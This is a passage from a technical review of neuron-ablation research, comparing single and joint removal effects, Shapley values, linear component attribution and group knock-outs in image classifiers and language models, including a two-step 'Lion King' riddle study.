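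Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, removed random groups of neurons from networks with three convolutional and two dense layers. They trained one network on digits, one on Japanese characters and one on pictures of clothing. All three lost little accuracy when a layer lost a small share of its neurons, so the researchers concentrated on removing 50 percent, which they repeated with 100 random draws. The effect varied widely between classes. In one damaged version of the network for Japanese characters, accuracy fell by 30.9 points on one class and by 0.4 on another. The researchers add that removing single neurons can't distinguish a neuron that is important in itself from one that is just a step on an important path. Removing two steps on the same path together would not help either, because removing either one or both has the same effect,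 as it does when two neurons form a conjunction.

### Neurons ranked by information

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked neurons by how informative each one is about the class, then removed them. One of their measures was mutual information, which is zero if knowing whether the neuron is on or off doesn't help to predict the class, and grows as the prediction improves. They trained 35 or 50 dense networks per setting on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, and removed neurons starting with the lowest-ranked, starting with the highest-ranked, or in random order.

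When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer, removing the most informative ones usually did the most damage in ReLU networks. When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing random ones, which makes informative neurons seem unimportant. However, the least informative neurons were mostly in the first hidden layer, whose general features the second layer needs. Amjad and colleagues describe their conflict with Morcos and colleagues as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Controls for joint removal should therefore come from the same layer as the neurons of interest.

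Amjad and colleagues say they removed neurons in groups because the joint impact is often greater than the sum of the single impacts, which they attribute to redundancy. For example, in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, which has 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Removing the other 150 therefore does not reduce accuracy as long as the 100 remain, and removing only the 100 leaves some ability to classify. Removing all 250 destroys that ability, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

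The layer is redundant in the sense that it carries more evidence than is required for the answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons back each other up, because 250 neurons with purely additive effects on the margin could produce the same result.

Another of their examples shows why neurons can be redundant in information but not in causal effect. Two neurons with identical outputs are redundant, they write, because one can replace the other if the outgoing weights are adjusted. But an ablation leaves those weights unchanged, so removing even perfect copies can have additive effects. The copies act as backups only if the response of a later part of the network levels off once it has received one copy.

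Their example of the opposite case is a class that depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is on. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine it. Ranking neurons by their individual information would put both at the bottom, even though the network fails if either is removed.

### What probes find and what removal affects

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, asked whether the groups of neurons from which a linear probe can best read a class are also the ones the network needs. They studied AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they divided the neurons of a layer into four equal strips by selectivity, then each strip into four equal parts by average activation. The 16 resulting groups had the same number of neurons, so size could not explain differences between them.

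They trained a probe on each group, then removed the group and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. This detects changes that accuracy misses, such as a fall from second to fortieth place. Probes worked well both on groups that responded strongly to the class and on groups that responded to almost everything else. But removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active had the largest effect. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60 places in any layer. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing several other groups also had an effect.

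Zero ablation probably explains part of this pattern. A neuron that responds to everything except bookcases is nearly inactive on a picture of a bookcase, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing, even if its inactivity is important evidence for "bookcase". Replacing its activation with its average over all images would switch it on, and might lower the rank of the correct class considerably. The finding that removing such groups has no effect may therefore not hold for other replacement values.

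Hayne and colleagues describe their main result as an interaction between selectivity and activity, meaning that the two properties together predict the damage from removing a group of neurons better than either does alone. They removed one group at a time, so the study did not test for interactions between groups.

The choice of group also matters when the selection rules seem equally good. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two statistical models that predict the activity of a face-selective region of the human brain from one layer of AlexNet. The models were about equally accurate. For each model, the researchers removed the 1 percent of neurons with the largest weights and measured the losses over 1,000 classes. The two sets of losses were only weakly correlated (0.149). Several of the classes that suffered most from one removal, such as "trombone",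 had photographs containing faces, while the other removal affected classes such as "container ship". An interaction between "the face neurons" and some other group could therefore depend on which model was used to identify them.

### Controls and measures

Random controls are more common in recent work. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* concerns sound, but its network is a transformer of a type first developed for images, with 36,864 neurons in its 12 layers. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono removed the 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz and, in a separate experiment, 22 neurons specific to both angry and happy speech. In the speech experiment, accuracy on those two emotions fell, with minor fluctuations for the others, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. In the music experiment, the random removal had no effect. The targeted neurons clearly matter more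 than an equal number of random ones. But the experiments didn't include single removals, so they can't show whether the targeted neurons matter more together than separately.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports an even larger contrast in image transformers. Removing the neurons that its method selected for a concept lowered accuracy by 33.85 points on average, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random neurons. The study measured changes in logits for convolutional networks but switched to accuracy for transformers, on the grounds that layer normalization, which rescales activations inside a transformer, can shrink differences in logits even when the decision changes. This is a fair objection to using the size of a logit change on its own. But when the decision changes, the original class's margin over the new winner must change sign, so measuring that margin would still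 detect the change.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) selects neurons in different layers by a joint score instead of ranking each one separately. It then tests the selected neurons by intervening on them and, separately, by keeping them while removing others. A joint score can find neurons that matter only in combination. But a group chosen for its joint effect will tend to show a large joint effect, so the random control should go through a comparable search.

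The size of a critical group also varies greatly within one system. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) examined a model that describes images in words. Its image encoder failed only after losing 8 to 26 percent of its 239,616 neurons. The small component that passes the encoder's results to the language model failed after losing 0.33 to 1.63 percent of its 9,216 neurons, or 30 to 150. A random group from one component would be a poor control for a targeted group from the other, even if the groups were the same size.

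The main studies differ in what they allow a reader to conclude about joint effects:

| Study | Neurons removed together | Control of the same size | Measure of the joint effect | Comparison with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Random sets | The sets are themselves random | Accuracy | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 or 10 neurons that most affect a class | Random sets | Class accuracy | None |
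| Bau and colleagues | 20 most important for a class | Least important neurons, no random sets | Class accuracy | None |
| Meyes and colleagues | Pairs, and up to 25% of a layer | None | Accuracy | Selected pairs |
| Amjad and colleagues | Sets ranked by information | Random sets | Accuracy | A general remark without figures |
| Hayne and colleagues | One sixteenth of a layer | 15 other groups | Rank of the correct class | None |
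| *What Do Neurons Listen To?* | 22 or 26 class-specific neurons | Random sets | Class accuracy | None |

Most of these studies control for size in some way, but the one that compares pairs with the sum of single effects does not, and none of them reports margins. They provide good evidence that a well-chosen group of neurons matters far more than a random group, and that removing neurons one at a time can badly underestimate the group's effect. They don't establish that the network combines the contributions of a group's members in any way other than adding them.

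*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) systematically counted interactions in a different kind of network, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. It removed internal features (patterns of activity, not single neurons) in pairs and triples and measured the effects on later features. The joint effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. Of 5,000 effects of triples, 4,703 were sub-additive, 290 were additive and 7 were super-additive.

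The study calls sub-additive effects redundancy, the same word that Meyes and colleagues use for super-additive ones. It also concludes from the near absence of super-additive effects that the model has no components that need several features at once. This inference is backwards when features are removed, because the joint effect for a strict conjunction is half the sum of the individual effects with two features and a third of it with three. Such components would therefore have been among the 4,703 sub-additive cases. That only seven cases were super-additive suggests instead that strict backup is rare among the features tested.

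## Sampling many combinations of neurons

The first hidden layer of the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied has only 190 pairs of neurons, so an experimenter could test them all. Inception-v3, a larger successor to InceptionV1, has 17,216 filters before its output layer, which form about 148 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. Researchers studying networks this large therefore test a random sample of combinations and summarize the results, usually as one score per neuron. The sum of several neurons' scores is a prediction of their joint effect, and the accuracy of such predictions is evidence about how much the neurons interact.

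### Shapley values

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, borrowed a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The players are the *n* neurons of a network, and *V*(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are working. Ghorbani and Zou replace the output of every other neuron with its average, and they don't retrain the network. The Shapley value of neuron *i* is

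φ_i = (1/*n*) × Σ [*V*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(S)] / C(*n* − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. The expression in square brackets is the improvement from adding neuron *i* to S. The formula averages this improvement over all sets of a given size, then averages the results over all sizes.

A neuron that never affects performance gets a value of zero, and two interchangeable neurons get equal values. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, each neuron's value is the sum of its values under those two measures. The values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every neuron removed. No other formula has all these properties.

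An exact calculation would require a run for every subset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling. They put all the neurons in a random order, remove them one by one, and record how much performance drops at each step. A neuron's average drop over all possible orders equals its Shapley value. Two shortcuts save time:

- Once performance falls below a threshold, they count the contributions of all the remaining neurons in that order as zero. Inception-v3 stops working after losing a random 10 percent or so of its filters, so this skips most of each order.
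- They keep sampling a neuron only while it is unclear whether it belongs among the 100 highest values. In a smaller network, this reduced the number of samples to 8.7 percent of what plain sampling needed.

Even so, Inception-v3 required about 45 million passes, each on a batch of 128 images.

Few filters had large values. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy on separate ImageNet test images from 74 to 38 percent, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou don't report the loss from removing each top filter alone, so these figures show that the group is critical but don't show whether its members interact.

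The researchers also ranked filters by their contribution to a single class, after excluding the 20 percent of filters that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing the top ten filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20 percent. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values generally reduced a class's accuracy more than removing those with the largest single effects. If the filters' effects simply added together, the two rankings would be identical, so the difference suggests that interactions matter. However, they scored each class on 25 images, so accuracy could only change in steps of 4 percentage points. Many single removals would therefore have shown no effect, which could partly explain the advantage of Shapley values.

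The values also depend on what *V* measures. Ghorbani and Zou computed a second set of values for Inception-v3 that measured each filter's contribution to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to cause a chosen error. These had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the values for ordinary accuracy.

### Why the score can't identify the arrangement

With two neurons there are only two orders. Neuron 1's Shapley value is therefore the average of what it adds when neuron 2 is absent and what it adds when neuron 2 is present:

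φ_1 = ½ × [*V*({1}) − *V*(∅)] + ½ × [*V*({1, 2}) − *V*({2})].

A Shapley value accounts for interactions between neurons by averaging over them, which removes the information about their sign. In a conjunction, neuron 1 adds 0 without neuron 2 and 1 with it, so its Shapley value is ½. In a backup circuit, it adds 1 without neuron 2 and 0 with it, so its value is again ½. Two additive neurons that each contribute half a point also get ½ each.

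| Circuit | Effect of removing one neuron | Shapley value of each neuron | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, half a point each | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Conjunction | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Backup | 0 | ½ | −1 |

A conjunction and a backup circuit need not have equal scores in a large network that breaks easily. Suppose a network works normally until it has lost 10 percent of its neurons and then fails completely. Only removals in the first tenth of each random order can then show anything about a particular pair. In a conjunction, removing neuron 1 has an effect if it comes in that first tenth and neuron 2 is still present, which happens in about 9.5 percent of orders. In a backup circuit, it has an effect only if both neurons are in the first tenth and neuron 2 is removed first, which happens in about 0.5 percent of orders. The pair therefore contributes about 0.095 to the score in the conjunction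 and 0.005 in the backup circuit.

These numbers differ, but they still don't identify the arrangement, because an additive neuron worth 0.05 would also score 0.005. The method is attractive partly because it assigns credit to backup neurons that single removals miss, but that credit may be very small in a network as fragile as Inception-v3.

### An index for pairs

The last column of the table is the Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens developed for pairs and larger groups of players. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give its formula. For neurons *i* and *j*, it is the weighted sum, over every set T that contains neither, of

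*V*(T ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *V*(T ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(T ∪ {*j*}) + *V*(T),

with weights |T|! (*n* − |T| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!. These weights give every size of T the same total influence. The expression is the interaction for switching on *i* and *j* while the neurons in T are working, so conjunctions are positive and backups negative, the reverse of the signs for removal.

Because the index covers many states of the network, it can reveal relationships that don't show up when everything else is intact. In the earlier circuit where any one of wheels, windows and car body is enough, every pairwise interaction under removal is zero, but the index for each pair is −½, which correctly indicates that they back each other up. In the circuit that requires the body and either wheels or windows, the index is −½ for wheels with windows and +½ for the body with either of them. Removing pairs did not reveal the body's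 link to the other two.

*Hedonic Neurons* (2025) groups neurons in language models using a score that takes less computation. The score measures the interaction of each pair while the rest of the network stays intact. It would be zero for all three pairs in the circuit where any one car part is enough.

Tsai and colleagues object that the interaction index doesn't divide up the total performance. In the two-neuron conjunction, the two Shapley values and the index add up to 2, but the circuit's output is only 1. They instead fit a formula with one term per neuron and one per pair to the performance of all subsets. For two neurons, the fit is exact and gives 0 for each neuron and +1 for the pair in a conjunction, and 1 for each neuron and −1 for the pair in backup. The terms add up to 1 in both cases.

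The same paper describes ordinary Shapley values as the best-fitting linear approximation to *V* under a particular weighting of the subsets. Another way to score neurons is therefore to fit a linear model directly, using subsets close to the intact network.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call this approach component attribution. In convolutional networks their components are filters, and in most of their transformers they are single rows of weight matrices. For each image, they remove a random 5 or 10 percent of the components by setting the weights to zero, and record the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. They repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times with different random sets, then use linear regression to find a constant *b* and one score *w_i* per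 component such that

margin ≈ *b* + the sum of *w_i* over the components still present.

They test the scores on new random sets by calculating the correlation between predicted and measured margins for each image and averaging over images.

| Network and task | Share removed in the test | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10%, 12.5%, 15% | 0.74, 0.70, 0.68 |
| One-layer dense network, CIFAR-10 | Same as in fitting | 0.85 |
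| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Same as in fitting | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 5%, 10% | 0.7, 0.6 |
| CLIP, objects with misleading text | 3% | Close to 0.7 |
| GPT-2, next word in short stories | 1%, 2.5%, 5% | 0.89, 0.85, 0.83 |
| Phi-2 (a language model), yes-or-no questions | 1%, 2.5%, 5% | 0.66, 0.66, 0.58 |

The linear model also made better predictions than four simpler methods for an ImageNet-trained vision transformer with 82,944 components. Shah and colleagues had no reason to expect such good results, because components of modern networks can interact in highly nonlinear ways. They suggest that the weaker predictions for larger removals may show the limits of a linear model.

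The scores are also good enough for choosing which groups of filters to remove. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, removing eight high-scoring filters out of 22,720 lowered accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66 to 20 percent while preserving overall accuracy. This confirms that high-scoring filters can have a large joint effect, but not that the effect equals the sum of their scores.

### What a good linear fit implies

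A correlation of 0.74 means that the linear model accounts for about 55 percent (0.74²) of the variation in the margin across random removals, and a correlation of 0.65 means about 42 percent. Some of the remaining variation is estimation error, but probably not much in ResNet-18, where using a fifth as many runs lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65. The rest must come from interactions, including any created by measuring the margin against the highest-scoring other class instead of a fixed one.

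A linear fit can be good even when interactions between neurons are large. When an experimenter removes a random 10 percent of a large network's neurons, any two particular neurons are both missing only about 1 percent of the time, so the regression has few examples in which their interaction matters.

Suppose a classifier's margin is the sum of many conjunctions, each made of two neurons and worth one point. A neuron's partner is present 90 percent of the time, so the best linear fit gives each neuron a score of 0.9. The linear model therefore predicts that removing a whole pair lowers the margin by 1.8 points, when the true drop is 1. Its predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with the measured margins. If every pair were a backup pair, each neuron would score 0.1, and the predicted drop for a whole pair would be 0.2 instead of 1. The correlation would then be only about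 0.43.

A good fit is therefore compatible with a network made entirely of conjunctions. It is also compatible with many backups, because they seldom affect the margin in these tests. If nine tenths of the pairs were backups and one tenth were conjunctions, the correlation would still be about 0.82. A good fit does imply that the interactions contribute little to the *variation* between random removals of that size. A pair chosen for its joint effect could still deviate greatly from the prediction. Similarly, in Tomaszewski's artificial system, adding single effects predicted most joint removals well but failed on the planted pairs.

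The share of neurons removed also affects what the scores mean. As that share approaches zero, the scores of the conjunction and backup neurons would approach 1 and 0, their single effects in the intact network. With 10 percent removed they score 0.9 and 0.1, and with half removed they would both score 0.5, as they do with Shapley values.

A better test of additivity is whether single effects measured in the intact network predict joint effects, as they would perfectly if all effects were additive. When Shah and colleagues removed 5 percent of the components of the ImageNet ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and measured margins was only 0.34, compared with 0.65 for the fitted scores. Many filters must therefore have a different effect when about 1,100 others are missing than when the network is intact. The regression probably does better because it can account for the average change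 in each filter's effect. With so few components missing, conjunctions of two neurons would hardly change the effects, so backup, combined effects of many neurons, or a change of rival are more likely explanations.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) derives a similar result for removing training data instead of neurons. The coefficients of a linear fit approximate local influence when second-order interactions are close to zero. A large gap between the fitted scores and the effects of single removals therefore suggests that these interactions are not negligible.

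Smaller interventions appear to make the linear model more accurate. When Shah and colleagues halved activations in ResNet-18 instead of setting weights to zero, the correlation was above 0.75 for most shares between 1 and 40 percent. One would expect this if interactions shrink faster than single effects as the changes get smaller, as they do under the curvature bound of Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

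Targeted groups can behave very differently from random ones. In a language model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) outside a known circuit. The margin fell by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but rose by 1.08 when the circuit was already removed. Fixed scores for the outside heads could not predict both results. The interaction between the circuit and the rest is −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52, larger in magnitude than either effect.

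Whether modeling interactions is worth the extra runs depends on whether the goal is to find the important parts of a network or to learn how they combine. *ProxySPEX* (2025) modeled interactions from random removals of attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that they accounted for a markedly larger share of the output's variation in deeper layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that modeling interactions reconstructs outputs more accurately but isn't necessary for finding the most important heads. Its linear method identified heads for arithmetic about as well with 300 runs as *ProxySPEX* did with 500. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions between pairs of the most important neurons in two language models, and found them too noisy to improve on ranking neurons by their individual effects.

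### NeurFlow's groups and "interaction" weights

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) use single scores to build a map of neuron groups for each class. For each target neuron, they find the 50 image patches that activate it most and call these the neuron's concept. They then look for its core neurons, the small set in the previous layer whose removal replaces the most patches in that top 50.

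Integrated gradients estimates each neuron's influence, because testing every possible set would be infeasible. The method scales the neuron's activation from near zero to its actual value in 50 steps, averages the gradient of the target neuron's activation across those steps, and multiplies the average by the neuron's actual activation. The 16 neurons with the largest absolute scores usually become the core neurons. The procedure starts from the class logit and repeats layer by layer toward the input.

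Cao and colleagues sort each core neuron's top patches into clusters that produce similar activations, then put two neurons in the same group if a cluster from one resembles a cluster from the other. A neuron that responds to both petals and leaves can therefore belong to two groups. This suits polysemantic neurons, but anyone measuring an interaction between such groups would first have to deal with the overlap.

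The knock-out tests covered 50 classes in ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Removing core neurons consistently lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons. The difference was largest in a late layer of GoogLeNet, where removing the core neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero and removing random ones barely changed it. In the opposite test, the network kept much more of its accuracy when only the core neurons remained than when only random ones did. Neither test compares the effect of intervening on several neurons together with the sum of the effects of intervening on each one alone.

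Cao and colleagues came closer to that comparison in another experiment. They added up the sizes of the single scores in random groups of 1 to 50 neurons and checked how well the total predicted the change in a target neuron's top patches. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. It declined as the groups grew. Interactions could explain the decline, but so could the measure, which can't rise any further once all 50 patches have changed. Adding sizes also ignores the scores' signs, although removing both a neuron that excites the target and one that inhibits it may have little net effect.

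NeurFlow's "interaction weights" measure how strongly a group of neurons in one layer influences a group in the next, and are calculated by adding up the scores of the connections between them. They don't measure whether the joint effect of two groups differs from the sum of their separate effects. If a car neuron simply adds the signals from wheels and windows, both would have large weights, but the interaction between them would be zero. A network that only adds signals can therefore have many large interaction weights.

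Cao and colleagues also score how confidently a group of neurons detects its concept. They divide each neuron's activation by that neuron's maximum, then take the geometric mean across the group. Two neurons at 0.9 give a score of 0.9, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.01 give about 0.09. Because the formula itself makes the score high only when every neuron in the group is active, this requirement isn't evidence that the network needs all of them.

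### Keeping a random subset

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a layer a task needs. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of neurons from the layer before the output, and trained a new linear probe on those neurons to classify a different set of images. With 20 percent of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of a ResNet50, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5 percent of the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole layer. Five random subsets of each size gave similar results, so the information isn't concentrated in a few neurons.

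The share of neurons that they could discard while keeping 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy varied with the network and task:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (a vision transformer) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

When the researchers retrained ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer, they needed more than 90 percent of the layer to approach full accuracy. This kind of redundancy seems to require a wide layer. Changing the amount of dropout during training barely affected the redundancy, although one might expect dropout to increase it.

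This appears to happen because the neurons' activity varies together. A random set of more than about 20 percent of the layer's neurons worked about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions that capture the most variation in the layer's activity. But the losses from smaller subsets fell mainly on a few classes.

These results are compatible with the finding that removing 30 filters ruins Inception-v3, because the methods differed. Ghorbani and Zou removed critical filters chosen from the whole network, many of them in early layers, and left the remaining weights unchanged. Nanda and colleagues kept random neurons from one late layer and trained a new probe each time, so its weights could adapt to the missing neurons.

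Suppose ten neurons carry identical signals and each adds 1 to a margin. Removing eight lowers the margin from 10 to 2, because the remaining two still add only 1 each. A new probe, however, can adapt by giving each of them a weight of 5, which restores the margin to 10.

Even without retraining, keeping only a subset of neurons tests whether that subset is sufficient for a task, while removing it tests whether it is necessary. If 20 percent of a layer is sufficient, the other 80 percent is unnecessary as long as that 20 percent remains. But that 20 percent may not be necessary either, since another random fifth might work just as well. If an experimenter divided such a layer into five random parts, each sufficient by itself, removing any one part or any four would reduce accuracy only slightly, while removing all five would reduce it to chance.

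## Group knock-outs in transformers

A group of 12 neurons has only 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, so an experimenter can test them all, whereas the subsets of a network with thousands of neurons have to be sampled. The most thorough comparisons of single and joint effects use small groups of neurons in language models.

### A choice between two words

A language model is a classifier with one class for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 50,257 classes. Few of them matter for any particular question, so researchers write prompts with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and measure the margin between the model's scores for the two.

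A common example is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary" and the tempting mistake is "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out that such prompts are easy to score because the answer is a single token. GPT-2 small completed 79.7 percent of them correctly in that study.

The ratio of the two answers' probabilities equals *e* raised to the power of the margin. With a margin of 2.57, "Mary" is about 13 times as probable as "John", whatever the probabilities of the other 50,255 tokens. Using the same rival in every run avoids the false interactions that appear when the strongest rival changes. However, this margin doesn't show whether a third word has become more probable than both.

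### The Lion King riddle

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a demonstration by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of the film *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the answer changed to "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

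The answer takes two steps. The main character of the film is Simba, and Scar killed Simba's father. "Simba" is the intermediate result, or bridge, so the changed answer looks as if the model had completed only the first step, which would be evidence about composition. But Goodfire reported only the effect of the whole group, so it is unclear whether all 18 neurons were necessary and whether their effects add up. Yavuz notes that the public write-up also doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the size of the group or what replaced the neurons' activations.

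The 32-billion-parameter model did not fit in the memory Yavuz had available, so Yavuz used four smaller models and selected new groups of neurons. For each question, Yavuz used gradients to estimate the effect of every neuron in the relevant layers, then measured the real effects of the most promising ones. Yavuz selected 12 neurons, the six with the strongest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Yavuz then measured the margin for all 4,096 subsets of these neurons, intervening only at the last token of the prompt, and compared the results with those for 12 random neurons from the same layers.

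### Capital cities: additive effects without content

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities. Each question offered two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and the margin was measured between the two letters. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing the random neurons had almost no effect.

The effects were almost perfectly additive. The sum of the single effects accounted for 99 percent of the variation across subsets, and no pair of neurons had an interaction above the noise threshold. Zeroing the same neurons also lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions that were not used to select them.

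When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with the values they take on other capital questions, the margin did not change, even though the results above would usually count as good evidence that the neurons hold information about capitals. The activations are nearly constant. A typical neuron in the group has an activation of about 2.53 and deviates from its average by only about 0.12, or 5 percent. If a neuron's effect is roughly proportional to the change in its activation, this replacement should change the margin by around 1 percent, compared with 27 percent for zeroing.

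Zero ablation therefore removed a constant signal that the model needs to produce an answer, and there is no sign that it removed anything about Paris. The random control could not reveal this because most random neurons don't matter for the task. A control that replaces the content but leaves the constant signal in place is much more informative.

The constant signal must still combine with something specific to the question. A fixed contribution to the logit for "A" would help when A is correct and hurt when B is. But the group supported the correct letter in both cases, and the same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions even after Yavuz swapped the options. Later layers most likely combine the constant signal with information about the question from elsewhere in the network. The effects of the 12 neurons can be additive even if the group interacts strongly with the rest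 of the network.

### Two-step questions: from Scar to Simba

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered nearly all the individual steps but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Their typical mistake was to give the answer to the first step (the bridge), such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. The experiments covered questions that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1.

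Yavuz intervened by patching, running the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copying the activations of 12 neurons into the run on the full question. The margin was the logit of the final answer ("Scar") minus the logit of the bridge ("Simba"), so it was negative when the bridge had the higher logit.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
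| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions where patching all 12 neurons flips the margin | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Questions where the written answer then starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Questions where 12 random neurons flip the margin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
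| Joint effect as a share of the summed single effects (fitted slope) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons.

Subsets typically had about four fifths of the effect predicted by summing the single effects, so they were moderately sub-additive. Few pairs had a clear interaction, but many small interactions could easily account for the shortfall. The 12 neurons form 66 pairs. If the full group falls short of the sum by a fifth and the shortfall is spread evenly over the pairs, each pair's interaction is only about 0.4 percent of the group's effect. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it exceeded both 5 percent of that effect and three times the numerical noise.

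The subsets that share no neuron are harder to interpret. Patching either subset alone flips the answer, as does patching both, so all three interventions have an effect of 1. If patching counts as removing support for "Scar", this is the conjunction pattern, and "Scar" depends on both subsets. If it counts as switching on support for "Simba", either subset is enough, as in a backup circuit. Patching did both, typically lowering the answer's logit by 3.7 and raising the bridge's by 4.1.

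The starting margin explains much of the pattern. Among the 28 questions whose answer the full group could flip, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had non-overlapping subsets that could each flip the answer, compared with only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact contrast is unreliable, but a smaller margin is easier for a small subset to overcome. Whether a set of neurons is the unique cause of an answer therefore depends partly on how close the model was to giving a different one.

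Sub-additivity also helps explain how two separate subsets of a group can each flip the answer. Suppose patching the full group lowers the margin by 1.8 times its original value, which is typical of two of the models. A flip requires an effect of more than 1, so if the effects were additive and all in the same direction, two subsets that each flipped the answer would have a combined effect of more than 2. With sub-additive effects, each subset could have an effect of 1.1 while both together have an effect of 1.8.

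### What the shift shows about two-step composition

The intervention takes activations from a question whose answer is "Simba", at the position where the model is about to answer, and copies them into a second question, whose answer is "Scar". The patched neurons may simply promote the word "Simba". If so, the model would be answering the first question instead of stopping halfway through the second, and the result would not show that the intact model works out "Simba" on its way to "Scar".

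Part of the effect doesn't require the bridge. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin typically fell by 85 to 92 percent of its original value. Patching with activations from the matching first-step question lowered it by 152 to 189 percent. Roughly half the effect may therefore come from disrupting support for "Scar", which many replacement values would do.

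Unlike the group for capitals, the two-step groups carry content. Their subset effects ranked almost identically on rephrasings of the same question. On other two-step questions, patching the group from the matching first step typically lowered the margin by only 9 to 18 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that the groups perform a general second step, such as finding the capital of any country. Several questions asked for a capital, and a component for that step might transfer between them, but the published figures pool all pairs of questions, so they don't show whether it does.

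A more direct test of composition would replace one bridge with another, for example by patching in the representation of Kenya in place of France while the model answers the question about the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country. If the model answered "Nairobi", later layers would evidently be applying a rule to whatever country they receive, whereas an answer of "Kenya" would mean the patch had only promoted a word. Yavuz did not run this test, but cites work by Arora and colleagues that comes closer to it. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step in questions about a city, its state and the state capital, and steering those neurons changed the output.

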